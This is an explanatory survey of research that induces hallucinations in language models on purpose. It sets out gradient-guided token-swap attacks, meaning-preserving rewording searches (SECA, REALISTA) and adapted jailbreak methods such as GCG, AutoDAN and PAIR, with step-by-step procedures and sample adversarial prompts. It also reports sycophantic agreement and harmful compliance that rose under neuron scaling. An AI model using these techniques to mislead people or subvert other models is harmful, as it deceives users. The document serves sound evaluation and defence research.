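# Inducing hallucinations in language models on purpose, and describing them as distribution shifts

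## What counts as a hallucination, an induced one, and a distribution shift

A language model is a program that continues text. A hallucination is a fluent answer from the model that is false or unsupported by its source text, but is worded as confidently as a sound answer. Hallucinations occur in ordinary use, but researchers also cause them on purpose by rewording questions, surrounding them with misleading text, retraining the model, or altering its internal activity while it runs. They then measure what differs inside the model when an answer goes wrong. They hope to learn what a hallucination is, and whether developers could reduce hallucinations without damaging whatever else the model does.

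A language model asked for the value of p in 24 = 2p will normally answer 12. If the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model may answer 8 and give a worked explanation, as happened in a case from *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented medicine name, "volor pri octacap", so any company a model names as its manufacturer is a fabrication. Both errors are called hallucinations, even though the model could solve the algebra problem and there was nothing to know about the medicine. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are one kind of thing, and about whether anyone can reduce them without changing anything else.

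### How an answer comes out

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is added to the text, and the step repeats, without any check on whether the text is true. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) and so on, with each token depending on everything before it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Sampling instead picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can give a right answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth.

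A language model turns a prompt into probabilities through a series of layers. A small model such as Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 of them. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and outputs a revised list, which is called the token's hidden state at that layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, each hidden state is roughly 4,000 numbers long. Anyone who has a model's weights can read its hidden states and overwrite them partway through a run.

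### False to the world, or false to the text

What counts as a hallucination can depend on the field. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation may call this reply a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while someone who works on general question answering may not, because it is true.

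A *factual error* is a hallucination that contradicts the world or invents something about it. An *unfaithful answer* departs from the text the model was given, whether or not the answer is true. For example, the test set FaithEval includes deliberately false passages, so a faithful answer is wrong about the world and a factually correct one counts as a failure. Some papers call unfaithful answers "intrinsic" hallucinations. They use "extrinsic" less consistently. Liu and colleagues trace a usage in which it means a statement that nobody can verify from the source, while *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses it for a statement that the training data does not support.

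Liu and colleagues propose to clear up the confusion by requiring test designers to state three things: what the test treats as true (a document, a database, the world), how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and a claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown. This is a good rule for labelling, but a definition broad enough to cover both kinds of error cannot show that they arise in the same way.

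The other distinction is how the error came about. An *induced hallucination* is one that an experimenter caused, through the prompt, the context, training or a change to internal activity. A *spontaneous* one occurs on an ordinary, unaltered question. The term "hallucination" entered machine translation through induced cases, in experiments where slightly changing a sentence produced a translation unrelated to it. Liang and colleagues kept only questions that their models could answer, which were 347 multiple-choice exam questions on which every target model gave the correct option its highest probability. A wrong answer to a reworded version is then an *error despite knowledge*, meaning that the same model gets the question right under other conditions. The made-up manufacturer cannot be such an error. An induced error of any kind shows only that the failure is possible, and measuring how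 often people encounter it in normal use requires a separate count.

### Four things called a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a measurable difference between two sets of data or internal states. Papers on hallucination use the phrase, or similar terms such as "drift", for at least four different comparisons.

In its oldest sense in machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between a model's input and its training data. The invented medicine is a clear example because no training text contains facts about it. Most cases are less clear, because outsiders can seldom inspect a large model's training data and have to infer unfamiliarity from signs such as the rarity of a name. The phrasing of the reworded algebra question may be unfamiliar, but its subject certainly isn't.

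Internal drift compares a model's hidden state before and after its context grows. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state of the last token, typically in the final layer, for a question on its own. They then added snippets of text over fifteen rounds, recording the state after each one. Their main measure is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(hₜ, h₀), where h₀ is the state before any addition and hₜ is the state after round t. The distance is 0 when the two state vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

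For a *layer-to-layer shift*, the prompt and context are fixed. In *HALLUSHIFT*, Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025) compare a token's state at layer l with its state r layers later. The softmax function first converts each state into positive numbers that sum to one. They use cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, and average the results over the tokens of the answer. Every token's state changes between layers, so the hypothesis has to be that the states change by a different amount or in a different pattern when the answer is false.

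The *mean shift* is a difference between two groups of answers, not a movement. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, average the hidden states of many true answers and of many false ones at the same layer, then subtract the true average from the false one: δ = μ(false) − μ(true). The result is a direction in the space of hidden states.

A result about one of these comparisons does not automatically apply to another. Showing that a question is far from the training data does not show that its layer-to-layer shift is unusual, and a large drift under added context need not point along δ. A large drift may also mean little by itself. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) studied how prompts adapt a model to a task, not hallucination, but its control is relevant here. Meaningless padding of the same length as a useful prompt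 also moved the hidden states substantially, while performance fell. Even for a single comparison, transfer between datasets is doubtful, since the mean-shift directions that Lee and colleagues found on different datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12.

### Probes, scores and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer into a single vector h, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b, mapped to the range 0 to 1, gives the probability of a hallucination. A linear probe like this can recover only what the states already encode in a simple form, whereas a more complex classifier might compute the property itself. The hidden states come from an "observer", a model that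 processes the answer but need not have written it, so the probe can detect a hallucination without measuring anything that caused it.

The usual score for a detector is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random hallucination above a random sound answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, suppose a detector scores two hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first hallucination scores higher than all three sound answers and the second scores higher than two of them, so the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83.

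An AUROC describes performance only on the answers used to compute it. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues on one model, a probe on ready-made true and false answers reached 0.943, but the mean-shift direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model generated itself. A high AUROC can also come from differences in wording between true and false answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared that wording in HaluEval, a popular test set, and reached 0.98 without access to any model's internals.

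In *steering*, the experimenter adds a direction to the hidden states, or removes it, while the model runs. The sensible control is a random direction of the same size, because any large enough change to the hidden states alters the output. Lee and colleagues report that adding δ made one model less truthful on a multiple-choice test and that removing it made the model more truthful, and they checked this against ten random directions. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that their mean direction did no better than a random one, although the exact difference for each example transferred most of the effect.

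Attacks on prompts need a check that the prompt still looks like language. The common measure is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a reference model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that a prompt is fluent, but it doesn't measure meaning. Changing 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p leaves the prompt just as fluent but changes the correct answer. A *meaning-preserving attack*, which searches for a natural rewording of the same question that gets a wrong answer, therefore needs a separate check on meaning.

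*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked questions on which the attack produces the failure, and here the small print matters a great deal. Liang and colleagues count a question as a success if at least one answer in K tries picks a wrong option and goes on to a hallucinated explanation, and they report K = 1, 10 and 30. A prompt that fails one time in twenty will, over thirty independent tries, fail at least once with a probability of about 79%. Their results for Llama-3-8B on microeconomics questions show how much this does:

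| Prompt | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 13% | 52% | 72% |
| Reworded question | 38% | 88% | 99% |

The rewording makes a real difference in every column. But the 99% figure alone would badly mislead readers about what happens when someone asks a question only once, and the 72% for untouched questions should appear next to it.

Sharma and colleagues define the success rate differently, as the share of originally faithful answers that become unfaithful under an equivalent rewording. They use greedy decoding, without repeated draws. Their failures include *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer or responds that it has too little information. Under one attack, whose search targeted the phrase "Unable to answer", 56.4% of the successes involved abstention. Declining to answer when the passage contains the answer is a kind of failure, and falsely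 claiming that the passage lacks it is close to an unfaithful answer. However, a bare refusal is not a hallucination, and the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

### Separable and controllable

Hallucination would be *separable* if some signal marked it and nothing else. A high AUROC on one dataset is not enough to show this. The signal would also have to work on other datasets and on the model's own answers, and it would have to not respond to things that only correlate with hallucination, such as rare names, low confidence or a tendency to agree with the user.

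Hallucination would be *controllable* if some intervention changed it and little else. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a fall in errors is weak evidence of control unless we also count the correct answers lost. Gao and colleagues scaled the activity of a small set of neurons that predict hallucination. Agreement with false premises, giving in when a user expressed doubt, and compliance with harmful requests generally rose and fell with that activity, so the intervention affected more than hallucination.

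A neuron can predict errors without affecting accuracy, or affect accuracy without predicting errors, and neither property shows that hallucination happens only there. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the neuron study and treated these claims separately. The neurons they selected predicted errors, and suppressing them had a small effect on accuracy, but 19 of the 22 closely tracked other units that had not been selected.

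There are four competing explanations for such results. The first is that a hallucination is an adversarial example, like an image altered too subtly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's label. The second is that models hallucinate when the input is unfamiliar and training gave them too little information about it. The third is that hallucination has its own mechanism, which researchers could locate inside the model and adjust. The fourth is that hallucination is an error in ordinary prediction, where the same process that produces true answers produces a likely but false continuation.

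## The view that hallucination is an adversarial example

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers. *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe hallucination in large language models this way. Earlier researchers had blamed noise in the training data, or the model memorising that data too closely. But Yao and colleagues could make a model state a falsehood of their choosing by changing some tokens of an ordinary question, or by using strings of gibberish that resemble nothing in the training data. They concluded that hallucination is a fundamental characteristic of language models, and perhaps just "another view of adversarial examples".

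The subtitle of Yao and colleagues' paper, "Hallucinations are not Bugs, but Features as Adversarial Examples", adapts the title of a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In the 2019 paper, a "feature" is a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the correct label but that people cannot see, so an attacker who changes those patterns changes the label the classifier assigns. Yao and colleagues use "feature" more loosely, to mean a basic property of the model, and they do not look for equivalent patterns in text.

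### Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen falsehood

Yao and colleagues collected common-sense questions that the models answered correctly, then made each answer false by replacing its subject, verb or object. For example, they replaced Steve Jobs with Barry Diller, a media executive, in "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs". The resulting false sentence is the target, ỹ. The attack searches for a prompt x that maximizes log p(ỹ | x), the log-probability of the target given the prompt.

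Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot nudge a prompt gradually towards the target. Trying every swap is also expensive: a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single replacements. The attack therefore uses gradients to make a shortlist. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. If e(i) is the embedding at position i and e(τ) is that of a possible replacement τ, the estimated gain from the swap is

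(e(τ) − e(i)) · ∇ log p(ỹ | x),

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the embedding at position i would raise the target's log-probability fastest. One round of the search then goes like this:

1. For each position in the prompt, shortlist the 256 replacements with the highest estimated gain.
2. Draw 1,024 candidate prompts at random from the shortlists, each differing from the current prompt by one token.
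3. Run the model on every candidate to find the target's actual probability. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation and can be badly wrong over a jump as large as a whole token.
4. Keep the best candidate and start the next round from it, stopping when the model produces the target or the rounds run out.

The search has two versions. The few-token version, which Yao and colleagues call a "weak semantic" attack, starts from the original question and runs for up to 128 rounds. It limits how many tokens may change, as a substitute for a proper check on meaning. The random-start version starts from 20 random tokens, places no limit on meaning, and runs for up to 1,000 rounds, or about a million trial prompts.

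On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the few-token version turned the Apple question into a prompt that begins "Who isCloud founder of Apple Barryentication Bowned technology company". The random-start version produced "just OUT by baz pom door PrivateTHE roof Who MAC founderuby". Vicuna's answer to both prompts was that Barry Diller founded Apple.

The first of these prompts contains the word "Barry". Others contain "Napole" where the target names Napoleon, or "Vincent" where it names van Gogh. Yao and colleagues noticed such tokens appearing during the search and took them as support for their theory, since the prompt was moving toward the target. A simpler reading is that the search found a hint, and adding the wrong answer's name to a question arguably changes the question.

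### Twenty-six questions

People judged whether each reply matched the planted falsehood. Yao and colleagues reported these success rates, shown here with the counts they imply:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Few tokens changed | 92.31% (24 of 26) | 53.85% (14 of 26) |
| Random start | 80.77% (21 of 26) | 30.77% (8 of 26) |

The paper doesn't give the size of its test set, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of 1/26. It also prints 26 examples of the few-token attack on Vicuna, with one question about Narnia appearing twice. Each question is therefore worth almost four percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for 24 successes in 26 runs from 76% to 98%, and for 8 in 26 it runs from 17% to 50%. Vicuna was clearly easier to attack than LLaMA-2, but the gap between the two attacks on Vicuna is three questions and could easily be due to chance.

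A bigger problem with the 80.77% figure is that the paper prints 21 random-start attacks on Vicuna, and in at least eight of them the reply is not the planted falsehood. Vicuna correctly named Martin Luther King in one and the lion in another, and in two more it asked for clarification. Even if all five unprinted attacks worked, the rate could be no higher than 18 in 26, or 69%. The reported rate equals 21 in 26, which suggests that the 21 printed attacks are the ones the paper counted as successes. If so, the true rate is at most half. The LLaMA-2 results are also overstated. In two of the 14 few-token replies, the model retracted the falsehood, in one case adding that "Charles Dickens did not write" *Romeo and Juliet* straight after naming Dickens as its author. A third reply dates the new millennium to 2001, which is correct by a strict reading of the calendar.

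Longer random-start prompts worked better on LLaMA-2, with success rates of 23.08% at 10 tokens, 30.77% at 20 and 65.38% at 30. The first increase was only two questions, so it means little. The second was nine, and *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found a similar increase in a larger study of the same model. With 200 Wikipedia sentences as targets, going from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate from 40% to 67%. A longer prompt gives the search more places to make changes.

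Yao and colleagues also tested a defence that computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, −Σ p log p, and has the model refuse if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. At a threshold of 1.6, roughly the entropy of an even choice among five tokens (in natural-log units), Vicuna still answered every original question, and it refused 46.1% of the random-start prompts and 61.5% of the few-token ones. But the model was right and confident on the original questions, so the test doesn't show whether high entropy would flag an ordinary hallucination, which can begin with a word the model predicts confidently.

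### What the theorem proves

The theoretical half of the case concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in the text. In a simplified attention block, the output at position i is a weighted average,

o(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W e(j),

where e(j) is the embedding at position j, W is a fixed matrix, and the attention weights A(i, j) are positive and sum to 1 over j. Theorem 1 in the paper holds that suitable changes to the embeddings can produce an arbitrary output.

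The proof takes two lines. Choose a token t, and suppose that we want the block to output W e(t). Add e(t) − e(j) to the embedding at each position j, so that every embedding becomes e(t). Then

o(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W e(t) = W e(t) · Σⱼ A(i, j) = W e(t).

The changes will also have altered the attention weights, but this makes no difference because a weighted average of identical values always equals that value. For example, 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.

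The algebra is correct, but it establishes much less than the paper concludes from it. The altered input is the token t repeated at every position, so nothing of the original question is left, whereas an adversarial example, by the paper's own definition, involves a small perturbation. Every position also receives the same output, so the construction cannot control positions separately. That output, W e(t), is not a word, and in a real model many further operations lie between one attention block and the probabilities of the next token. The proof does not cover the paper's step from the output of one block to "any rational or irrational response from LLMs".

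An accompanying experiment is better evidence. Yao and colleagues optimised the input embeddings for the full Vicuna-7B model and got it to output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, failing only on rarely used ones. This shows that someone who controls the embeddings can steer the whole model, at least for one token. But users can only enter tokens, not embeddings that lie between them.

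Neither the proof nor the experiment depends on the output being false. If we set t to "Jobs" instead of "Barry", the same two lines of the proof would still hold. The results show that a model's output can be steered towards truth as easily as towards falsehood, but they don't explain why the model makes mistakes when nobody is steering it.

### Forcing a true sentence

This objection applies to the attack as well as the theorem, and Cherepanova and Zou's experiments support it. They ran nearly the same search, with 20-token gibberish prompts, on 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful text. They counted a success only if the reply contained the target word for word. For the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, they succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 40% on LLaMA-2-7B. The LLaMA-2 rate is higher than the 31% that Yao and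 colleagues reported for falsehoods on LLaMA-2 with prompts of the same length. I would not rely on the exact comparison, since the scoring differed and short targets are much easier to force than long ones. But the method evidently doesn't need the target to be false. Forcing out a false line about Barry Diller therefore doesn't explain why models are sometimes wrong, any more than forcing out a line of Wikipedia explains why they are usually right.

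The forced outputs were also fragile. Removing a single token from a successful prompt cut its success rate to below 20%. Nobody would type such a prompt by accident, so Liang and colleagues consider nonsense-token attacks a poor guide to hallucination in real use.

The more interesting errors in *LLM Lies* are in the answers to unaltered questions. Vicuna-7B dated the start of the Second World War to 3 September 1939, "when Germany invaded Poland". Germany invaded on 1 September, but Yao and colleagues used Vicuna's reply as the correct answer. When asked what line separates the hemispheres, LLaMA-2 replied that it was the South Pole and that the South Pole lies at zero degrees latitude. An account of hallucination has to explain spontaneous hallucinations like these on easy questions.

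### Errors that nobody scripted

The best defense of the adversarial view is to drop the requirement that the attacker aim for a particular sentence. An attacker can get an image misclassified without choosing a particular wrong label in advance. If small changes to a question likewise produce more errors, and the attacker doesn't choose which errors, then we can't dismiss the false content as something the search put there.

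Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, ran an attack of this kind. They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to make them harder to read, less formal and less concrete. The rewriting instructions call for tangled syntax, unusual word order, metaphors and emoji. This needs no gradients and no access to the target model's weights, so it works on commercial models. GPT-4o then scored the factual errors in each answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more errors:

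| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 3.89 | 6.09 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.23 | 5.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.94 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.45 | 4.13 |

The effect persisted when the models had Google search results. GPT-4o mini with search scored 2.92 on the original questions and 4.80 on the rewritten ones, so a lack of available facts probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Wang and colleagues also re-ran the attack from *LLM Lies* for comparison. A filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity blocked all the prompts from that attack but none from their own.

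This improves on forcing a string, and it suggests that wording alone can make models less accurate. My main doubt is how much of the meaning survives. The rewritten questions had an average similarity of 0.66 to the originals, on a scale where a random pair scored 0.07 and identical questions score 1. A question full of metaphors and emoji may be harder for anyone to interpret, and some of the extra errors may be reasonable misreadings. Stricter control of meaning weakens token-swapping attacks considerably. When Sharma and colleagues added a meaning check to a gradient-guided search on newer small models, the search succeeded on 0 to 27% of questions.

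*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar view with an attack that alters pictures rather than wording. The altered pictures cause models describing them to produce "attention sinks", tokens, often punctuation marks, that draw a disproportionate share of attention from later text. Hallucinated details tend to follow these tokens in descriptions of unaltered pictures too. The attack has no preset target, raised the share of hallucinated sentences by up to 10.90%, and also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Because it exaggerates something that already happens in normal use, it is better evidence about spontaneous errors than an attack that forces a model to produce a particular sentence, though only for models that describe images.

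Even the improved version of the view covers, at most, some of the errors that people call hallucinations. An adversarial example needs a nearby input that the model handles correctly. Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer meet this requirement, but a fabricated manufacturer for an invented medicine does not, because no rewording of the question has a right answer that names a company.

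### Adversarial fragility as the opposite failure

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, accept that the two problems are related but put them at opposite extremes. Their theory borrows the form of the uncertainty relation in quantum mechanics:

Δm · Δp ≥ ½

Here Δp measures how much the model's sensitivity to small input changes varies across difficult cases, and Δm measures the thickness of the band of ambiguous cases. They cannot both be small. Training an image classifier to draw sharp boundaries shrinks Δm, so Δp has to grow, and tiny perturbations can then flip the label. On this account, Δm is large in a hallucinating language model. The prompt constrains the answer so weakly that many continuations fit about equally well, and the model produces whichever one its training favours.

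They test this with the cosine between the prompt's embeddings and the gradient of the model's loss on the prompt, which anyone with the weights can compute before the model starts its answer. They expected hallucination to go with a low cosine in prompts, although fragility had gone with a high cosine in images. On 500 maths problems, a low cosine predicted confident but wrong or unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.79). That is better than guessing or using the average entropy over the prompt, which scored 0.53, but a much simpler measure based on the margins in the model's raw token scores reached 0.685. When Zhang and colleagues used the same measures to choose among five paraphrases of each of 100 problems, the cosine picked a best-scoring paraphrase 83% of the time and the margin 81%. These results give little reason to prefer the theory behind the cosine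 to the ordinary idea that models err more when they are unsure.

The argument itself also has a gap. The inequality sets a minimum for the product of Δm and Δp, so it constrains a model only when that product is small. Hallucination is supposed to happen when the product is large, and there the inequality rules nothing out. The link to hallucination is therefore supported by the correlation but not by the inequality.

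The disagreement still has practical consequences. Yao and colleagues propose defending against hallucination in future with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs along with the right answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that suppressing hallucination by tying prompts more tightly to particular answers could make a language model as fragile as an image classifier, so that swapping in a synonym changes the output completely. It would be informative to train a language model adversarially and then count its errors on ordinary, unaltered questions, but neither group did this.

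## Rewordings that keep the meaning and change the answer

A fair test of the adversarial view needs rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged. Liang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed to meet this requirement in one of three ways. Some insert gibberish, as the gradient attack of Yao and colleagues does. Others tell the model to answer falsely, so a model that answers wrongly is only following instructions. The rest change the question, for example from 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p.

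Those two equations differ by one character, so most similarity scores would put them close together. Because similarity is not enough, Liang and colleagues require *semantic equivalence*, which means that each question logically implies the other. Their method, SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks), uses a language model to check this. The reworded question must also add no information, leave out nothing essential, keep the original meaning and have the same correct answer.

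### Searching among equivalent questions

Liang and colleagues set the attack up as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise log P(y\* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, x is the reworded one, and y\* is a wrong answer. SE(x, x₀) equals 1 if the checker finds the two questions equivalent. X is the set of questions that a second language model, the proposer, can write. This set approximates fluent language, assuming that a language model asked for a paraphrase will write a coherent one.

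The algebra question has four options: A is 4, B is 8, C is 12 and D is 24. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model's next token should be a letter. The attacker picks the wrong option that the model finds most likely, in this case B, and tries to raise its probability. The search goes like this:

1. Start with three copies of the original question as the candidates.
2. Have the proposer, GPT-4.1 nano, write three rewordings of each candidate. A script varies the instructions at random, for example by asking for a "creative" rephrasing or a "nuanced" restatement, so that the rewordings differ.
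3. Run the target model on each rewording, and keep those that make option B more probable than the best question so far does.
4. Have the checker, the larger GPT-4.1 mini, compare the survivors with the original question and discard any that are not equivalent.
5. Keep the three candidates that make B most probable, and repeat for up to 30 rounds.

The search covers at most 270 rewordings per question and takes about two minutes. It needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights or gradients, so it also works on some commercial models.

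The format matters because the model has to name an option before it does any working. In the algebra case, it chose B and then explained that p = 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8, which includes the correct answer but ends with the one it had already given. Liang and colleagues also inserted the wrong letter and let the models continue. The hallucinated explanations that followed mostly contained false statements, with fewer misreadings of the question. So SECA directly causes only a one-token error, and the false explanation follows from that error.

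### One try and thirty tries

Within thirty tries, SECA raised the success rate from 48.2% to 80.3% on Llama-3-3B, from 63.5% to 81.2% on Llama-3-8B, and from 10.2% to 36.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures come from subsets of 218 questions that Liang and colleagues used to compare SECA with a gradient attack. The gradient attack succeeded on 6.3%, 9.9% and 0.6% of questions, respectively, which is lower than the rates for the unchanged questions. It started by adding a gibberish suffix that made the wrong option less likely, and its search never fully reversed that drop. It was a weak baseline, though, because it tried only 32 candidates per step, while the search by Yao and colleagues tried 1,024.

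The 63.5% on unaltered questions is so high because one hallucination in thirty randomly sampled answers counts as a failure. Liang and colleagues' results on all 347 questions also include single tries. These are the averages for five of the seven main target models, giving the 16 exam subjects equal weight:

| Model | Original, 1 try | Reworded, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
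|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

The single-try columns are the better evidence for the adversarial view. Three of the models almost never failed on the original wording but failed on about a fifth of the reworded questions.

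Comparing one try with thirty also shows that a minority of reworded questions fail often, while most hardly ever fail. If every reworded question had the same 18% chance of making GPT-4o mini fail, thirty tries would produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure is 28%. The pattern is even clearer for GPT-4, whose average failure rate on the first 30% of the questions rose only from 29% at one try to 34% at thirty. The Llama models' errors on unaltered questions are instead occasional and spread over many questions, which is why a 4% rate grows to 47%.

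On the stronger models, then, the successful rewordings seem to change the model's most likely answer. An adversarial example should do that, but so should a rewording that has changed the question, because a model that correctly answers the new question will pick the option scored as wrong every time.

### How lenient the checker is

Liang and colleagues had two volunteers with a science or engineering education judge whether pairs of questions were equivalent. One volunteer accepted 77% of the rewordings the checker had passed, and the other accepted 68%. Neither accepted any the checker had rejected, so its only mistakes were passing rewordings it should have rejected. The sample may have been small, since the published figures fit 52 pairs, of which the checker passed 31 and the volunteers 24 and 21.

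The paper also reports an equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA's prompts, but this adds no evidence that the prompts kept their meaning, because the checker that computed the error had already filtered them.

If we discard a third of the successes on Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate falls from 37% to about 25%, still well above the 10% for unaltered questions. But a third may be too few to discard. SECA's search favours rewordings that make the wrong option more probable, and those whose meaning has drifted towards that option do this very well. Faulty rewordings could therefore be more common among the successes than among the pairs that the volunteers saw.

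In one printed example of how drift can begin, the original question is about the "wild progenitor" of maize. After several rounds of rewording, a candidate question is about the "historical plant" that people recognise as its ancestor. Most readers would probably give the same answer to both, but losing a word like "wild" could matter in another question.

The design also lacks a control set of equivalent rewordings chosen at random. Liang and colleagues started from questions that the models got right, so even harmless rewording could only lower the score. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the search and how much from rewording the question at all. The same gap weakens their finding that longer questions with a more varied vocabulary cause more hallucinations. They instructed the proposer to write "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich" questions, so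 the successful rewordings would have tended to be longer and more varied anyway.

Liang and colleagues also report that rewording changed answers less often in subjects that depend on recall, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that depend on reasoning. For GPT-4o mini with one try, the rate was 3% in international law and 34% in conceptual physics. This would make sense if unusual wording makes it harder to work out an answer than to remember one. But the rate was 32% in clinical knowledge, which also depends on recall, so the pattern is far from consistent.

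### Wider searches

SECA can only find questions that its proposer writes. *REALISTA* (ICML 2026), a later method, searches in latent space, where a list of numbers represents each question. An attacker can move through this space in small steps, which is impossible with whole words. But most points in the space don't correspond to a valid rewording, so earlier latent attacks often produced text that no longer meant the same as the original question.

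REALISTA restricts the directions in which the search can move. For each question it builds a dictionary of edits, each of which gives an equivalent and coherent rewording when used alone. Schematically, if z₀ represents the original question and d₁, d₂ and so on are the edits, the search adjusts the weights α in

z = z₀ + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

and then turns z back into words. For the algebra question, one edit might replace the equation with a phrase about doubling, and another might change "what is the value of p" to "find p". The search can combine these in any proportion, so it reaches questions that no single edit would produce. A mixture of two valid edits isn't automatically valid, however, so the final question needs its own check on meaning.

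On open-weight models, *REALISTA* did as well as or better than earlier realistic attacks. More importantly, it succeeded against large reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, when they answered in their own words. Earlier realistic attacks had failed in this setting. Liang and colleagues had not tested any reasoning models, partly because the position of the answer token is hard to predict after a long chain of reasoning. REALISTA's success shows that fragility to wording is not just a by-product of making a model choose a letter before it thinks.

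Wang and colleagues widened the search by accepting looser paraphrases. Some of the rewritten questions printed in their paper differ in meaning from the originals. They tested whether five kinds of aid meant to keep answers factual would help with the rewritten questions. Web search, the most direct aid, barely changed GPT-4o mini's errors on them. But it hadn't reduced errors on the original questions either, so the comparison can't show whether an aid that works on ordinary questions would stop working on reworded ones.

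### When the answer is in the document

A better way to rule out missing information is to put the answer in front of the model. Many commercial systems do this by retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Sharma and colleagues kept the documents fixed and let the attacker change only the question. They tested ten models on three datasets:

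- FailSafeQA has questions about long financial documents, such as annual reports.
- ANAH-v2 has questions about people, places and events, with shorter and easier passages.
- FaithEval, in the version used here, has only deliberately false passages.

They adapted five attacks, most of which other researchers had designed to make models produce harmful text. GCG uses gradients to replace words in the question, and AutoDAN replaces words with synonyms. PAIR has one language model rewrite the question repeatedly, using feedback from another model that judges the answers. The fourth is a version of SECA for free-form answers. SRA leaves the question as it is and adds up to three tokens at the end. These are the average success rates on the five open-weight models, which have between one and eight billion parameters:

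| Attack | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| GCG | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| PAIR | 15% | 16% | 31% |
| SECA | 32% | 23% | 49% |
| SRA | 45% | 30% | 65% |

SRA has the highest rates, but it isn't really a rewording attack, and Sharma and colleagues caution that it is not strictly comparable with the others. In one case, it added the letter "A" after a question about the cause of an earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B treated this as the start of a multiple-choice test, made up four options and chose a wrong one. The letter added no facts, but it suggested a different task. Among attacks that do change the wording, those that use a language model to write whole sentences were much more successful than those that replace words.

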